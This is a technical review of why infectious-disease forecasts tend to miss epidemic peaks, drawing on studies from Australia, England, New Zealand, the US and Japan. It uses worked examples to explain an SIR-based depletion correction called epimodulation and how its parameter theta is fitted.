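*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates about 100,000 predictions from July 2020 to December 2022 and shows how the direction of the error changes as a peak approaches. Under contract with the national government, four teams forecast daily cases in Australia's eight states and territories up to 28 days ahead. Two teams used SIR-type models. A third used a branching process, which simulates each case infecting a random number of others, and the fourth used an autoregressive model that drew on case counts from around the world.

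They looked at forecasts made within four weeks before or after the largest peak of each variant's wave. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high. Those made within a week of the peak tended to be too high. Moss and colleagues also found that forecasts tended to predict much larger peaks than the ones that followed, although in their examples from early 2022, the intervals were wide enough to include the real peaks.

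Simple extrapolation is enough to produce this pattern. In the invented series used earlier to compare ARIMA, Holt-Winters and splines, admissions peak in week 7. Forecasts made in week 3 by repeating the latest weekly increase are too low by 20 to 70 admissions over the next four weeks. Forecasts made the same way in week 6 are too high by 40 admissions in the first week and 470 in the fourth. The early forecasts are too low because the weekly increases are still growing, and the later ones are too high because the increases are about to shrink and then turn into decreases. These opposite errors can cancel out, so a model's average bias over a wave may be close to zero even if it does badly on both sides of the peak.

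Errors in peak dates can follow a similar sequence. *Assessing the reliability of medical resource demand models*, a study of COVID-19 hospital forecasts in the United States, reports that early releases of Columbia's model put peaks too early on average and later releases too late.

Australia's forecasts were worst in the first Omicron wave, when they consistently put the peak about two weeks too late. Cases were surging in January 2022, staff shortages were disrupting food supplies, and governments urgently wanted to know when the wave would peak. Moss and colleagues argue that the forecasts were still useful because they correctly predicted that cases would start falling within weeks. That seems fair for a government deciding whether to take emergency measures, but a two-week error would have caused more trouble for a hospital planning its staffing.

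### Spline models in England and New Zealand

The most direct evidence about splines comes from the UK Health Security Agency, which forecasts influenza admissions in England up to 14 days ahead and had five influenza models by the end of the 2024–25 winter. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) re-ran all five models for every week of the season, combined them in every possible group of three, and estimated how much each model improved or worsened the groups' scores.

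The cubic regression spline did the most harm around the peak, in late December and early January. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to forecast roughly exponential growth, which is a straight line on a log scale. That kind of forecast also had the largest errors in the invented series.

Three other models, exponential smoothing, a random walk and a Gaussian process, did well around the peak. A random walk forecasts no change from the current level, and a Gaussian process is a flexible curve whose forecasts drift back towards a constant average. Kennedy and colleagues explain that all three gave forecasts that were flat or returned to an average. The models did well because they added little or no further growth to a level that was about to fall, not because they had detected an approaching peak.

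The spline is still worth using, because its forecasts were reasonable before and after the peak and it belonged to one of the two groups of three models that did best over the whole season. The exponential smoothing model, which replaced it in the other group, could also forecast quite poorly near the peak when used alone. The agency's published influenza ensembles did much better than the individual models, with a population-adjusted WIS 58% lower on average. But the agency paused its forecasts over Christmas, as agreed with the health service, and influenza peaked during the pause, so hospitals had to rely on older forecasts in the weeks that were hardest to predict.

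New Zealand's forecasters used a spline to estimate how fast infections were growing and a separate model to forecast them. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Young and colleagues, 2026) compared the spline's estimates made during the 2025 winter with estimates from the complete data. For influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) admissions, the two differed most near the peaks, where the real-time estimates showed admissions still increasing. The spline penalises changes in the growth rate, which must fall from positive to negative at a peak. A forecast that extended this curve would therefore have started with too steep a slope.

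The forecasts came from a renewal equation in which R_t gradually drifts back towards 1. The influenza forecast of June 29, made at about the peak, had very wide intervals and was somewhat too high. The next week's forecast was better. Both the spline and the renewal model were least accurate when the growth rate was changing quickly. Plank and colleagues add that some forecasts near peaks were good, possibly because the 2025 peaks were gradual. The influenza data came from only four Auckland hospitals, and their 95% intervals were too wide, containing 99.6% of the outcomes.

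### Mechanistic models at the peak

Gibson and colleagues tested their correction on ARIMA, Holt-Winters and a spline because none of the three explicitly represents a peak. If that omission were the main source of error, mechanistic models should do clearly better when an epidemic peaks, but the evidence that they do is weak.

In *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) made weekly forecasts for six large US states over the first year of the pandemic, up to two weeks ahead. They compared two mechanistic models built on the renewal equation, EpiEstim and EpiNow2, with three empirical ones: a seasonal ARIMA model, a Gaussian process and Prophet, a program that fits a trend whose slope can change. On average, the empirical models were at least as accurate as the mechanistic ones. Both kinds often overestimated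 peaks. In Arizona in January 2021, most of the five models overestimated the peak two weeks ahead and did not predict the decline that followed.

The Gaussian process had the best overall score and was particularly good in periods of decline, because its forecasts turned down sooner than those of the other models, though they tended to be too low overall. Prophet had the worst overall score but was the best at predicting weekly increases of more than 25%. Readily extending a trend makes a model useful for warning of a surge, but it also makes the model overshoot when the surge ends.

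Banholzer and colleagues forecast with EpiEstim, which is a mechanistic model, but they held R_t at its latest estimate even as forecast infections accumulated. When that estimate is above 1, forecast cases keep growing throughout the forecast, much as they do with a spline fitted on a log scale. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* reports the same failure for outbreaks in five cities, where renewal models with little or no attenuation projected continued exponential growth through the peak.

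The Australian SIR-type models included immunity but still missed the Omicron peak. Two teams changed their assumptions about immunity and the share of infections that testing detected, hoping to forecast smaller and earlier peaks. But when they fitted the changed models to the cases reported so far, the estimates of other parameters shifted to compensate, and the forecast peaks remained too large and too late. Over the whole study, on days with at least one case, the autoregressive model typically scored about as well as the ensemble, and the other three 7% to 19% worse. Around peaks, no model was consistently the most accurate.

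The influenza hub's results are no clearer. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the worst-scoring model of 2022–23 was a mechanistic one, with a relative WIS of 1.88, 88% worse than the persistence baseline. On a log scale, where errors at high counts carry less weight, the same model was 18% better than the baseline, so it probably made a few very large errors when or where admissions were high. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that empirical models generally did better than mechanistic ones in the six seasons before the pandemic, when teams forecast visits to doctors for influenza-like illness, but that there was no consistent difference in the four seasons from 2021–22 to 2024–25, when they forecast hospital admissions. These scores cover whole seasons, however, so an advantage lasting two or three weeks around a peak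 might not show up in them.

Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested 14 models on 324 simulated outbreaks in a population of one million. The mechanistic models did better relative to the empirical ones at a 14-day horizon than at a 7-day one, as one would expect if the structure of an epidemic matters more at longer horizons. But the simulated outbreaks followed rules much like those built into the mechanistic models, so the test favoured those models. The individual models did worse on real COVID-19 data.

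### What extrapolation adds to the error

People overshoot peaks too. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* compares human forecasters with a hub ensemble in the summer of 2021. Both predicted too few cases at first, then overshot the peak of July 17 and predicted far too many cases for the three weeks after it. The human forecasters could consider vaccination, school holidays or anything else they thought relevant, so a formula that extends a trend can't explain their errors. Forecasters of every kind seem to fail to foresee the turn, in large part because there is little sign of it in the data beforehand.

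Extrapolation makes this shared error larger by adding growth that doesn't happen. In the invented series, the straight-line forecast from week 6 is 470 admissions too high in week 10, and 360 of those come from the added growth. England's experience is consistent with this, since the models with flat forecasts did well at the peak without predicting it. Some empirical models, such as a random walk, avoid the extra error, while it can also occur in mechanistic models, such as a renewal model with a fixed R_t above 1.

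Mechanistic models may forecast better than other models just after a peak. Before Victoria's COVID-19 peak of August 3, 2020, the University of Melbourne's SIR-type model forecast sustained exponential growth, and its error was 37% larger than the ensemble's. After the peak, it forecast a decline with high confidence, and its error was 31% smaller than the ensemble's, while the autoregressive and branching-process forecasts tended to stay too high. This evidence comes from only one wave, and Victoria had too few cases for the depletion of susceptible people to explain the decline.

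A correction for depletion might therefore remove the false growth, and perhaps make forecasts turn down sooner. It could not have helped with the forecast of December 10, 2025, which was already far too low, because multiplying it by a number below 1 would have lowered it further.

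## What data from before a peak can reveal

The height of an epidemic's peak depends on how many people the disease can still reach, but that number has almost no effect on case counts while growth is exponential. Forecasters who want to include susceptible depletion must therefore estimate the number from early data that contain very little information about it.

### Two epidemics with the same start

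Suppose SIR epidemics are spreading in two cities with R_0 = 2 and infections that last 10 days on average, so that new cases grow by about 10% a day. Each city's effective population is the number of cases that health authorities would count if every susceptible person caught the disease. It is 100,000 in City A and 200,000 in City B. City A might have a million susceptible people and report one infection in ten. City B might have two million and report the same share, or one million and report one in five. Both cities report 10 new cases on day 0.

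| Day | New cases, City A | New cases, City B | B higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72 | 73 | 1% |
| 30 | 189 | 195 | 3% |
| 40 | 467 | 504 | 8% |
| 50 | 997 | 1,203 | 21% |
| 60 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 50% |
| 66 | 1,750 (peak) | 3,110 | 78% |
| 73 | 1,610 | 3,500 (peak) | 117% |

On day 30, five weeks before City A's peak, the two daily counts differ by six cases. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 14. Yet City B's peak will be twice as high and come seven days later. The delay is the time cases take to double, because City B needs one more doubling to infect the same share of its population. At a growth rate r, doubling takes ln 2/r days, or 6.9 days when r is 0.1.

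In general, an effective population k times as large makes the peak k times as high and delays it by ln(k)/r days, where r is the daily exponential growth rate. If r is 10%, a forecaster who knows r but is unsure of the effective population by a factor of ten is also unsure of the peak's height by a factor of ten and of its date by 23 days. If r is only 3%, the uncertainty about the date rises to 77 days.

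### How long the estimates take to settle

Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how quickly a forecaster can learn about an epidemic from daily data. They simulated test results from an SIR epidemic and treated its transmission rate, recovery rate and initial share of susceptible people as unknown. They calculated how much more probable each one's true value became as data accumulated.

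The growth rate could be estimated earliest. After five days, its true value was over 25 times more probable than at the start. The height and date of the peak took longer to estimate, but by the time the epidemic peaked, their true values were more than 20 times more probable than at the start. The basic reproduction number and the final size of the epidemic remained poorly determined.

While growth is exponential, the data determine little except the growth rate, βS_0 − γ, where β is the transmission rate, S_0 is the initial susceptible share, and γ is the recovery rate. A high transmission rate with few susceptible people fits the data as well as a lower rate with many. Once infections start to level off, the range of plausible peaks narrows. The recovery rate becomes clear only during the decline, when it helps narrow the estimates of the other parameters. Case and colleagues repeated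 the exercise for epidemics of different sizes and speeds. In a quarter of them, the true value of S_0 was slightly less probable the day after the peak than before the forecaster had seen any data.

Real forecasters have a harder task, because Case and colleagues assumed the forecaster knew the testing rate and the initial number of infections, and they added little noise. Knowing the testing rate removes one of the ambiguities in the two-city example.

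Case and colleagues also found that milder epidemics are harder to learn about. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, report a related pattern for influenza admissions in California. They scored each season's regularity from 0% for pure noise to 100% for a perfect wave. Statewide scores ranged from 19.5% to 41.6% and were higher in seasons with higher peaks. But the score requires the whole season's data, so forecasters can't use it as an advance warning.

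The 2009 influenza pandemic in Japan shows how wrong an estimate of the susceptible population can be. In *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, Nishiura (2011) fitted a model to weekly case estimates. The model's only two unknowns were the initial reproduction number and the number of people susceptible at the start. Cases peaked in the last week of November.

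| Data up to | Initial reproduction number | Estimated susceptible people |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks before the peak | 1.14 | 11,308 million |
| 3 weeks before | 1.18 | 39 million |
| Peak week | 1.15 | 75 million |
| 3 weeks after | 1.15 | 72 million |
| End of the season | 1.13 | 83 million |

Six weeks before the peak, the estimated reproduction number was already almost right, but the estimated number of susceptible people was more than 90 times the population of Japan, so the model forecast at least 230 million cases in the peak week. Three weeks later, the mean absolute error was about 350 times smaller, although the forecast peak was now too low. For the forecasts made at the peak and three weeks after it, every later count fell within the 95% interval.

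Nishiura improved the earliest forecast by using information from outside the case counts. Capping the number of susceptible people at Japan's population cut the error by more than 99%, and fixing that number at the end-of-season estimate of 83 million cut the error further. A forecaster in October 2009 could not have known that estimate, but it agreed well with antibody surveys. Nishiura suggests that such surveys before and during an epidemic could improve forecasts.

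### The slowing of growth

Growth in the two cities does differ slightly from the beginning. In the SIR model, new infections grow at the rate βS − γ − βI, which falls as people catch the disease. For the two cities, this is approximately

$$r(t) \approx 0.10 - 0.3\,\frac{C(t)}{N}$$

as long as C, the number of cases so far, is small compared with N, the effective population. Each new case slows growth twice as much in City A as in City B. If forecasters could measure the growth rate exactly, they could work out N and hence the peak.

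On day 40, the growth rate is 8.5% a day in City A and 9.2% in City B. Suppose weekly totals are typically off by 10% because of chance, holidays and changes in testing. A growth rate calculated from two consecutive weeks then has a typical error of about 2 percentage points a day, which is more than the 1.5 points by which City A's growth has slowed since the start. Using more weeks reduces the error but mixes older, faster growth into the estimate.

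Reporting delays can make growth appear to slow when it hasn't. If only 90% of the latest week's cases have been reported, the daily growth rate looks about 1.5 percentage points lower than it is. With this error on day 40, City B would seem closer to its peak than City A. Similarly, in late July 2025, Plank and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 cases in New Zealand were falling faster than the complete data later showed. Health authorities revised the latest counts upwards the following week.

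These difficulties also affect corrections to forecasts. In Gibson and colleagues' correction, the only fitted parameter stays at zero until growth slows, and mpox forecasters found it hard to estimate from early data how quickly R_t would decline.

### When slower growth does not lead to a peak

In a plain SIR epidemic, slowing growth does eventually lead to a peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied an epidemic in which it might not. Their model adds confinement to the SIR equations: susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. In the long run, a share p/(p + q) of them remains exposed, so confinement reverses the epidemic only if

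$$R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q} < 1$$

If the measures fall short of this threshold, the curve still bends as growth slows for some weeks, but growth then continues at a lower exponential rate until too few people remain susceptible to sustain it.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active COVID-19 cases from March 1 to March 29, 2020. Schools had closed on March 11, and a strict lockdown had begun on March 14. The model fit the data well but gave only a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak. Active cases peaked around April 18. However, Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on March 30, the day after the data ended, and these tighter measures may have caused the peak, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

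Small differences in behaviour can decide whether confinement makes an epidemic peak. In a simulation by Castro and colleagues based on the Spanish estimates, 0.7% of confined people leave confinement each day. On day 18 of confinement, cases are still growing by about 13% a day, and confinement alone never brings growth below 2% a day. If only 0.2% left each day, growth on day 18 would be about 12%, and the epidemic would peak roughly six weeks after that. A forecaster would have to distinguish 12% growth from 13% on day 18 to know whether a peak was coming.

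The simulated data had no errors or gaps, yet the growth phase was compatible with very different futures, and adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. Castro and colleagues conclude that forecasters can give probabilities for a turning point but cannot predict its date with certainty. They are more pessimistic than Case and colleagues largely because in their model an epidemic can slow without reaching its peak. A forecaster who assumes that every slowdown is due to depletion of susceptible people rules out the futures that account for most of this uncertainty.

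A forecast can also turn down too soon. In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, Schienle (2026) reports that many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned too early. For severe respiratory infections in hospital, they predicted a downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February.

### Detecting a peak and forecasting one

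In October 2026, CDC announced a new website that it said identifies outbreak peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at the state level, and up to a week and a half earlier at the community level (WSB-TV, *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever*, 2026). *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (Halliburton, 2026) gives an example of the website's output, a probability of over 99% that influenza was growing in Missouri. This probability describes the current trend, but not when influenza will peak or how high.

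CDC's *Behind the Model* explains how CDC estimates R_t from emergency department visits. CDC first estimates how many recent visits hospitals have yet to report, then uses a smooth curve to project visits two weeks ahead. It moves this curve back by the average time between infection and visit, about five days for influenza and eight for COVID-19, to estimate how many people are catching the disease now. It then uses the renewal equation to calculate R_t from these infections. CDC labels an epidemic "growing" if the probability that R_t is above 1 exceeds 90%, and "not changing" if that probability is between 25% and 75%.

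As of August 2026, *Behind the Model* gave no figure for how much earlier the tool identifies peaks. It reports that in the 2024–25 season the tool predicted emergency visits a week ahead at least as well as the method it replaced. The October claim could still be right in a limited sense. Infections start to fall before emergency visits do, and health officials usually wait a few more weeks to be sure that a fall in visits is real. A tool that shortens this wait detects the peak earlier without forecasting it. The tool's two-week projection also depends on a smooth curve, so it may keep rising after the real trend has turned, as splines do.

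An evaluation of the earlier method suggests that it was better at warning of rises than of peaks. CDC's *Partnership Spotlight* reports that the COVID-19 estimates indicated growth in May 2024, before it appeared in other surveillance data, and that in September they helped confirm that a fall in emergency visits was a real decline and not the result of missing reports.

During the COVID-19 wave of summer 2026, CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024), in its August 28 update, estimated that infections were growing or likely growing in 48 states and declining in none. On September 13, the epidemiologist Caitlin Rivers (2026) judged in *Outbreak Outlook* that the wave was at or just past its peak, because the share of positive tests had levelled off, emergency visits had stayed the same for two weeks, and CDC now listed 15 states as not changing or declining. The August estimate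 may well have been correct, but it did not indicate that the peak was less than three weeks away.

Even detecting a turning point after it has happened may take a week or more. Hsieh and Cheng's *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* (2006) found that the three turning points of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto became detectable 5 to 10 days after they occurred. Detection still matters for forecasts, because the sooner a forecaster knows that growth has stopped, the fewer forecasts will project further growth.

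### Other reasons for a downturn

A fall in the transmission rate β also lowers R_t. If β varies over time,

$$R_t = \frac{\beta(t)}{\gamma}\,S(t)$$

and case counts contain information about the product of β and S, but hardly any about each one separately.

Suppose R_t has fallen from 2 to 1 and the reported cases amount to 2% of the population. The same reported cases could fit different explanations for the fall, depending on the share of infections the authorities detect. If they detect one in 25, half the population has been infected, and depletion explains the whole fall. If they detect one in two, only 4% has been infected. Depletion then lowers R_t from 2 to 1.92, so transmission must have dropped by 48% for some other reason.

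Castro and colleagues treat the infected share of Spain's population as small, so policy is the obvious alternative to a shortage of susceptible people as an explanation for the peak there. People may also change their behaviour without being ordered to. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) modelled people who reduce their contacts as deaths rise, and found that infections can level off while most of the population is still susceptible. This response can also produce a plateau or repeated waves, because people relax when deaths fall.

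School holidays reduce contacts among children and can change how many people get tested or see a doctor. In New Zealand, the 2025 winter holidays ran from June 28 to July 13, and COVID-19, influenza and RSV all peaked around then. Plank and colleagues could not separate the effect of the holidays from the depletion of susceptible people. COVID-19 cases fell for about two weeks and then levelled off, and growth picked up slightly from mid-July, just after the holidays ended. That timing fits a holiday effect, but it is weak evidence from a single winter.

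A change of season can end an epidemic too. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, notes that mosquitoes become scarce from May each year, so the 2016 outbreak would probably reach its turning point before then. The case counts could not provide this rough limit on the date, and the study's projections of the outbreak's total size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

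New variants can make total case counts misleading, because the total combines epidemics that may be moving in opposite directions. Suppose an old variant causes 900 cases a week and is falling by 20% a week, while a new one causes 100 and is growing by 50%. Total cases run 1,000, 870, 801, 798 and 875. The total falls for three weeks, as if the epidemic had peaked, although the new variant is growing throughout. In New Zealand, a new influenza variant arrived in about August 2025 and kept activity unusually high into November and December, well after the winter's first peak.

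Antibody surveys, genetic sequencing and data on people's movements can help separate these causes, but they are often late or missing when a forecast is due. The cause matters most for what happens after the peak. People who have gained immunity usually stay protected for at least the few weeks that a forecast covers, so a decline caused by depletion tends to continue. If the decline came from fewer contacts, cases can rise again as soon as schools reopen or people return to work.

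## Epimodulation, a depletion factor applied to any forecast

A forecaster can build an expected slowdown into an epidemic forecast without knowing what will cause it. Gibson and colleagues' method, epimodulation, multiplies a model's forecast by a depletion factor, a number that starts close to 1 and shrinks as forecast infections accumulate. A single fitted parameter, theta (θ), replaces separate estimates of the transmission rate, the number of susceptible people and the share of infections that lead to hospital admission.

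The base forecast can come from any model that gives a series of future counts. The method is therefore easy to try, since an agency can keep its ARIMA or spline model and add one line of arithmetic at the end.

### From the SIR equations to a multiplier

In the SIR model, dS/dt = −βSI, so the susceptible share shrinks at a proportional rate of βI. If t₀ is the forecast origin, integrating from there gives

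$$S(t) = S(t_0)\,\exp\left(-\beta\int_{t_0}^{t} I(s)\,ds\right)$$

New infections are βSI. Substituting this expression for S splits them into two parts:

$$\beta S(t) I(t) = \beta S(t_0)\, I(t) \times \exp\left(-\beta\int_{t_0}^{t} I(s)\,ds\right)$$

The term before the multiplication sign is the number of new infections that would occur at time t if the number of susceptible people had not changed since the forecast origin. The exponential is the share of people susceptible at the forecast origin who are still uninfected at time t.

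Gibson and colleagues put the base forecast in place of the first part and a running total of forecast admissions in place of the integral. If ŷ is the base forecast made at time T, the corrected forecast h steps ahead is

$$\tilde{y}_{T+h} = \hat{y}_{T+h}\,\exp\left(-\theta\sum_{j=1}^{h}\hat{y}_{T+j}\right)$$

When θ is 0, the forecast does not change. When θ is positive, the factor lies between 0 and 1 and falls with each additional week of forecast admissions.

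This rule is a heuristic because neither substitution is exact. The base forecast comes from a curve through recent counts, so it may not equal the infections that would occur if the supply of susceptible people stayed constant. If the base forecast already levels off, as a damped trend does, the correction may count the same slowdown twice.

The integral adds up the number of infectious people each day, whereas the working rule adds up new hospital admissions. The two totals are roughly proportional if a constant share of infected people enter hospital and each person stays infectious for about the same time. θ then includes the conversion factor between them. Admissions also lag behind infections, so the running total reflects infections from some days earlier.

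Since the sum starts at the forecast origin, the factor does not depend on how many people caught the disease before then. This is valid in the derivation because S(t₀) already accounts for earlier depletion. In practice, the level and slope of the base forecast have to reflect that depletion, and they may not do so well if the model extrapolates old growth. The rule also sums the uncorrected forecasts, so once the base forecast overshoots, the sum overstates how many people will have been infected.

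### Correcting the straight-line forecast

In the invented series used to compare ARIMA, Holt-Winters and splines, admissions reached 500 in week 6, and repeating the latest increase gave forecasts of 590, 680, 770 and 860. Here is the correction with an illustrative θ of 0.00025:

| Week | Outcome | Base forecast | Running total | Depletion factor | Corrected forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
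| 7 | 550 | 590 | 590 | 0.86 | 509 | 41 |
| 8 | 540 | 680 | 1,270 | 0.73 | 495 | 45 |
| 9 | 480 | 770 | 2,040 | 0.60 | 462 | 18 |
| 10 | 390 | 860 | 2,900 | 0.48 | 417 | 27 |

The correction lowers the MAE from 235 admissions to about 33, below the persistence baseline's 55. The corrected forecast peaks in week 7, as the epidemic did. The correction does not reduce the error in that first week, because it turns a forecast that was 40 too high into one that is 41 too low. Nearly all of the improvement comes in the third and fourth weeks, when the base forecast is furthest off and the running total is largest.

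This θ is close to the best possible value for these four weeks, and nobody could have picked it in week 6. With a θ of 0.0001, the forecast is still rising in week 10, at 644, and the MAE is 117. With 0.0005, the forecast falls to 202 by week 10 and the MAE is 170. Both forecasts are more accurate than the uncorrected one, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on θ.

### When a corrected forecast peaks

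Suppose the base forecast grows exponentially at a rate r. The depletion factor shrinks at a rate of θ times the current base forecast, so the corrected forecast grows at the rate

$$r - \theta\,\hat{y}(t)$$

The corrected forecast peaks when this rate reaches zero, which happens when the base forecast reaches r/θ. If the base forecast started far below that level, the depletion factor has fallen to about 1/e (0.37) by then, so the corrected peak is about 37% of r/θ.

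For example, repeating the latest percentage growth in the invented series gives 610, 744, 907 and 1,106 admissions. The exponential growth rate is about 0.198 a week, so with a θ of 0.00025 the threshold is 794. The base forecast passes this threshold between weeks 8 and 9. The corrected forecasts are 524, 530, 515 and 477, with a peak in week 8. The correction reduces the MAE from 352 to 40. A straight-line forecast peaks sooner after correction because its percentage growth is already falling. A flat forecast has no growth to offset the factor, so any positive θ makes it decline from the first week.

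Doubling θ halves the level at which the base forecast reaches the threshold and brings the corrected peak forward by ln 2/r, the time the base forecast takes to double. Similarly, of the two simulated cities in the discussion of early data, the one with twice the effective population needed one more doubling to reach its peak. But θ corresponds only loosely to one divided by the effective population, as City A shows.

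City A's epidemic follows the SIR equations exactly, with an effective population of 100,000. An exponential forecast from day 0 starts at 10 new cases a day and grows by 10% a day forever. Correcting it with different values of θ gives these peaks:

| | Day of peak | New cases at peak |
|---|---|---|
| SIR epidemic | 66 | 1,750 |
| Corrected, θ = 0.00001 | 69 | 3,680 |
| Corrected, θ = 0.00002 | 62 | 1,840 |
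| Corrected, θ = 0.00003 | 58 | 1,230 |

The first value of θ, one divided by the effective population, puts the peak at more than twice its true height. Each infection that depletion prevents would have led to others, so in a real epidemic the effect compounds. The depletion factor leaves out this compounding because the base forecast keeps growing as if there were no depletion. Tripling θ compensates at first, and the corrected forecast on day 40 is 465 cases against the true 467. But the correction later becomes too strong, so the forecast peak comes eight days early and is 30% too low. A value between the two gets the height nearly right but puts the peak four days early.

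So even with perfect data, no single θ reproduces the whole SIR curve. θ therefore has to be chosen by how well it works on past forecasts. The mismatch matters less for forecasts of up to four weeks, which cover only part of the curve.

### Fitting theta to past forecasts

Gibson and colleagues choose θ by cross-validation. They take forecasts that the base model would have made at earlier dates, correct them with different values of θ, and keep the value that gives the smallest squared error against what happened:

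$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta \ge 0}\ \sum_{T,\,h}\left(y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}\,e^{-\theta\sum_{j=1}^{h}\hat{y}_{T+j}}\right)^2$$

The outer sum runs over earlier forecast origins and all horizons. The paper's fitting equation omits the running total from the exponent, probably by mistake, since the two versions give very different values. In the straight-line example, a least-squares fit to the four outcomes gives a θ of about 0.00024 with the running total and 0.0006 without it. Using the second value in the working rule would lower the forecasts so far that the MAE would be 213, hardly better than with no correction.

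The least-squares fit is also why the method needs data from earlier waves. Suppose a forecaster in week 6, one week before the peak, has data only from the current wave. Ten straight-line forecasts made in weeks 2 to 5 can be compared with known counts. Nine were too low, and the tenth was too high by only 10 admissions. Shrinking them would have made them worse overall, so the best θ is 0 and the correction does nothing.

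Suppose the city had an identical wave the year before. Fitting θ to all the straight-line forecasts from that wave, made in weeks 2 to 9 and compared with counts up to week 10, gives about 0.00017. With this value, the corrected forecasts from week 6 of the new wave are 534, 548, 544 and 525. They peak a week late and decline too slowly. Their MAE is 56, which is much better than 235 but only matches the persistence baseline.

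The fitted θ is lower than the ideal 0.00025 because it is a compromise between phases of the epidemic. Forecasts from the growth phase were too low, which pulls θ toward zero, while forecasts made near the peak were much too high, which pulls it up. Gibson and colleagues recognise this and suggest that fitting θ to specific phases of past waves, such as growth or the peak, might work better than averaging over the whole period. But forecasters would then need to know which phase the current wave is in, which is hard to tell from data collected before the peak.

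θ also depends on the scale of the counts. A θ of 0.00025 halves a forecast once the running total reaches about 2,800 admissions. In a town with a tenth as many admissions and a wave of the same shape, the four-week total would be 290, and the same θ would lower the fourth week's forecast by only 7%. Each place therefore needs a value suited to its size. For the same reason, a θ learned from a very large wave will hardly bend the forecast of a small one.

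### Results for the three empirical models

The method's developers first tested it on a simulated epidemic with two waves of new infections. *A New Tool for Healthcare Gives Better Outbreak Forecasts*, a press release from UT Austin, where several of them work, shows that the ARIMA forecasts typically made the peaks too high and too long, while the corrected forecasts followed the curve more closely. A simulation is a fair check that the rule works as intended, but susceptible depletion can be the main reason for a peak in a simulated epidemic, which favors a method based on that depletion.

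The tests on US hospital admissions are more informative. Gibson and colleagues ran ARIMA, Holt-Winters and spline models with and without the correction and compared each model with its own uncorrected version. They also applied the correction to the forecasts of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble:

| Base forecast | Average cut in MAE, whole period | Average cut in MAE around peaks |
|---|---|---|
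| Three empirical models, COVID-19 | 10.2% | 20.7% (Omicron wave) |
| Three empirical models, influenza | 19.5% | 25.4% |
| Hub ensemble, COVID-19 | 5.2% | 10.0% |

Over the whole period, all three methods improved, by 8.2% to 12.5% for COVID-19 and by 17.6% to 23.2% for influenza, so the benefit does not depend on any one model. This fits the earlier comparison of the methods' formulas, in which all three tended to continue a rising trend in nearly the same way.

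The preprint's abstract gives the average COVID-19 improvement as 9.1%, but the figures in its results table average 10.2%. The table is more likely to be right, because a simple average of three numbers ranging from 8.2% to 12.5% cannot be below 9.6%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

In a release accompanying the journal version in October 2025, UT Austin reported that the method increased accuracy by "up to 55%" during peaks. That is much higher than the figures in the table because it describes the most favourable case, while the table gives averages. An average is the better guide for a health department deciding whether to adopt the method. A 20.7% cut reduces a typical miss of 1,000 admissions to about 790.

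This is far less than the improvement in the invented series, even with θ fitted to an earlier wave. Real waves differ in size and speed, and the counts are noisy. Many forecasts in the tests also came from weeks when admissions were low or the base model was doing well, so there was little overshoot to remove.

The influenza gains were nearly as large over the whole period as around peaks. This may be partly because weeks with high counts dominate a season's MAE, so a method that helps mainly at peaks can substantially improve the overall score.

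Gibson and colleagues made influenza forecasts every week for one to four weeks ahead, as FluSight requires, and report that the correction did not harm performance at any horizon. Under the formula, the correction's effect should grow with the horizon because the running total does. One week ahead, little depletion has accumulated and the base model has had little time to go wrong. Hospitals that plan staffing several weeks ahead would therefore benefit more than those that plan only for the coming week.

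The improvement for COVID-19 shrank over the three years of the test. This may be because θ depends on scale. The Omicron wave of early 2022 was very large, and a value of θ that suited it would have been too small to turn down the forecasts for the lower waves that followed. Forecasts may also have overshot less in later waves, because those waves rose more slowly. Either way, an average over three years probably overstates the improvement a forecaster could have expected by the end of the period.

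All the percentages in the table describe point forecasts. Lowering the median does not determine how wide the interval around it should be. Multiplying every quantile by the same factor makes the interval narrower, measured in admissions, just when the forecaster is least sure what will happen. In the straight-line example, an interval from 600 to 1,120 around the fourth-week forecast of 860 would become one from 291 to 542 around 417. Its width would fall from 520 admissions to about 250, even though the forecaster has added an uncertain assumption about θ.

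### Correcting the hub's ensemble

The percentage improvements in the ensemble test are modest, but they matter in practice because an ensemble is usually among the most accurate forecasts available, and any further gain raises the standard that other models have to meet. ARIMA and Holt-Winters are simple models that an agency might use for lack of anything better, so even a large improvement may leave their forecasts mediocre.

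Gibson and colleagues retrospectively applied the depletion factor to the hub's weekly forecasts made from June 7, 2021, to May 29, 2023, for 1 to 28 days ahead. The MAE fell by 5.2% over the whole period and by 10.0% across the nine-week periods immediately before the four major peaks.

Epimodulation has less error to correct in an ensemble, which averages the forecasts of many teams. Some of their models already include susceptible depletion, and a few that turn down early can offset others that keep climbing. The remaining error is the part that most of the models share. A gain of 10% suggests that the ensemble still tended to forecast too high as peaks approached, and that a single parameter could remove part of this bias.

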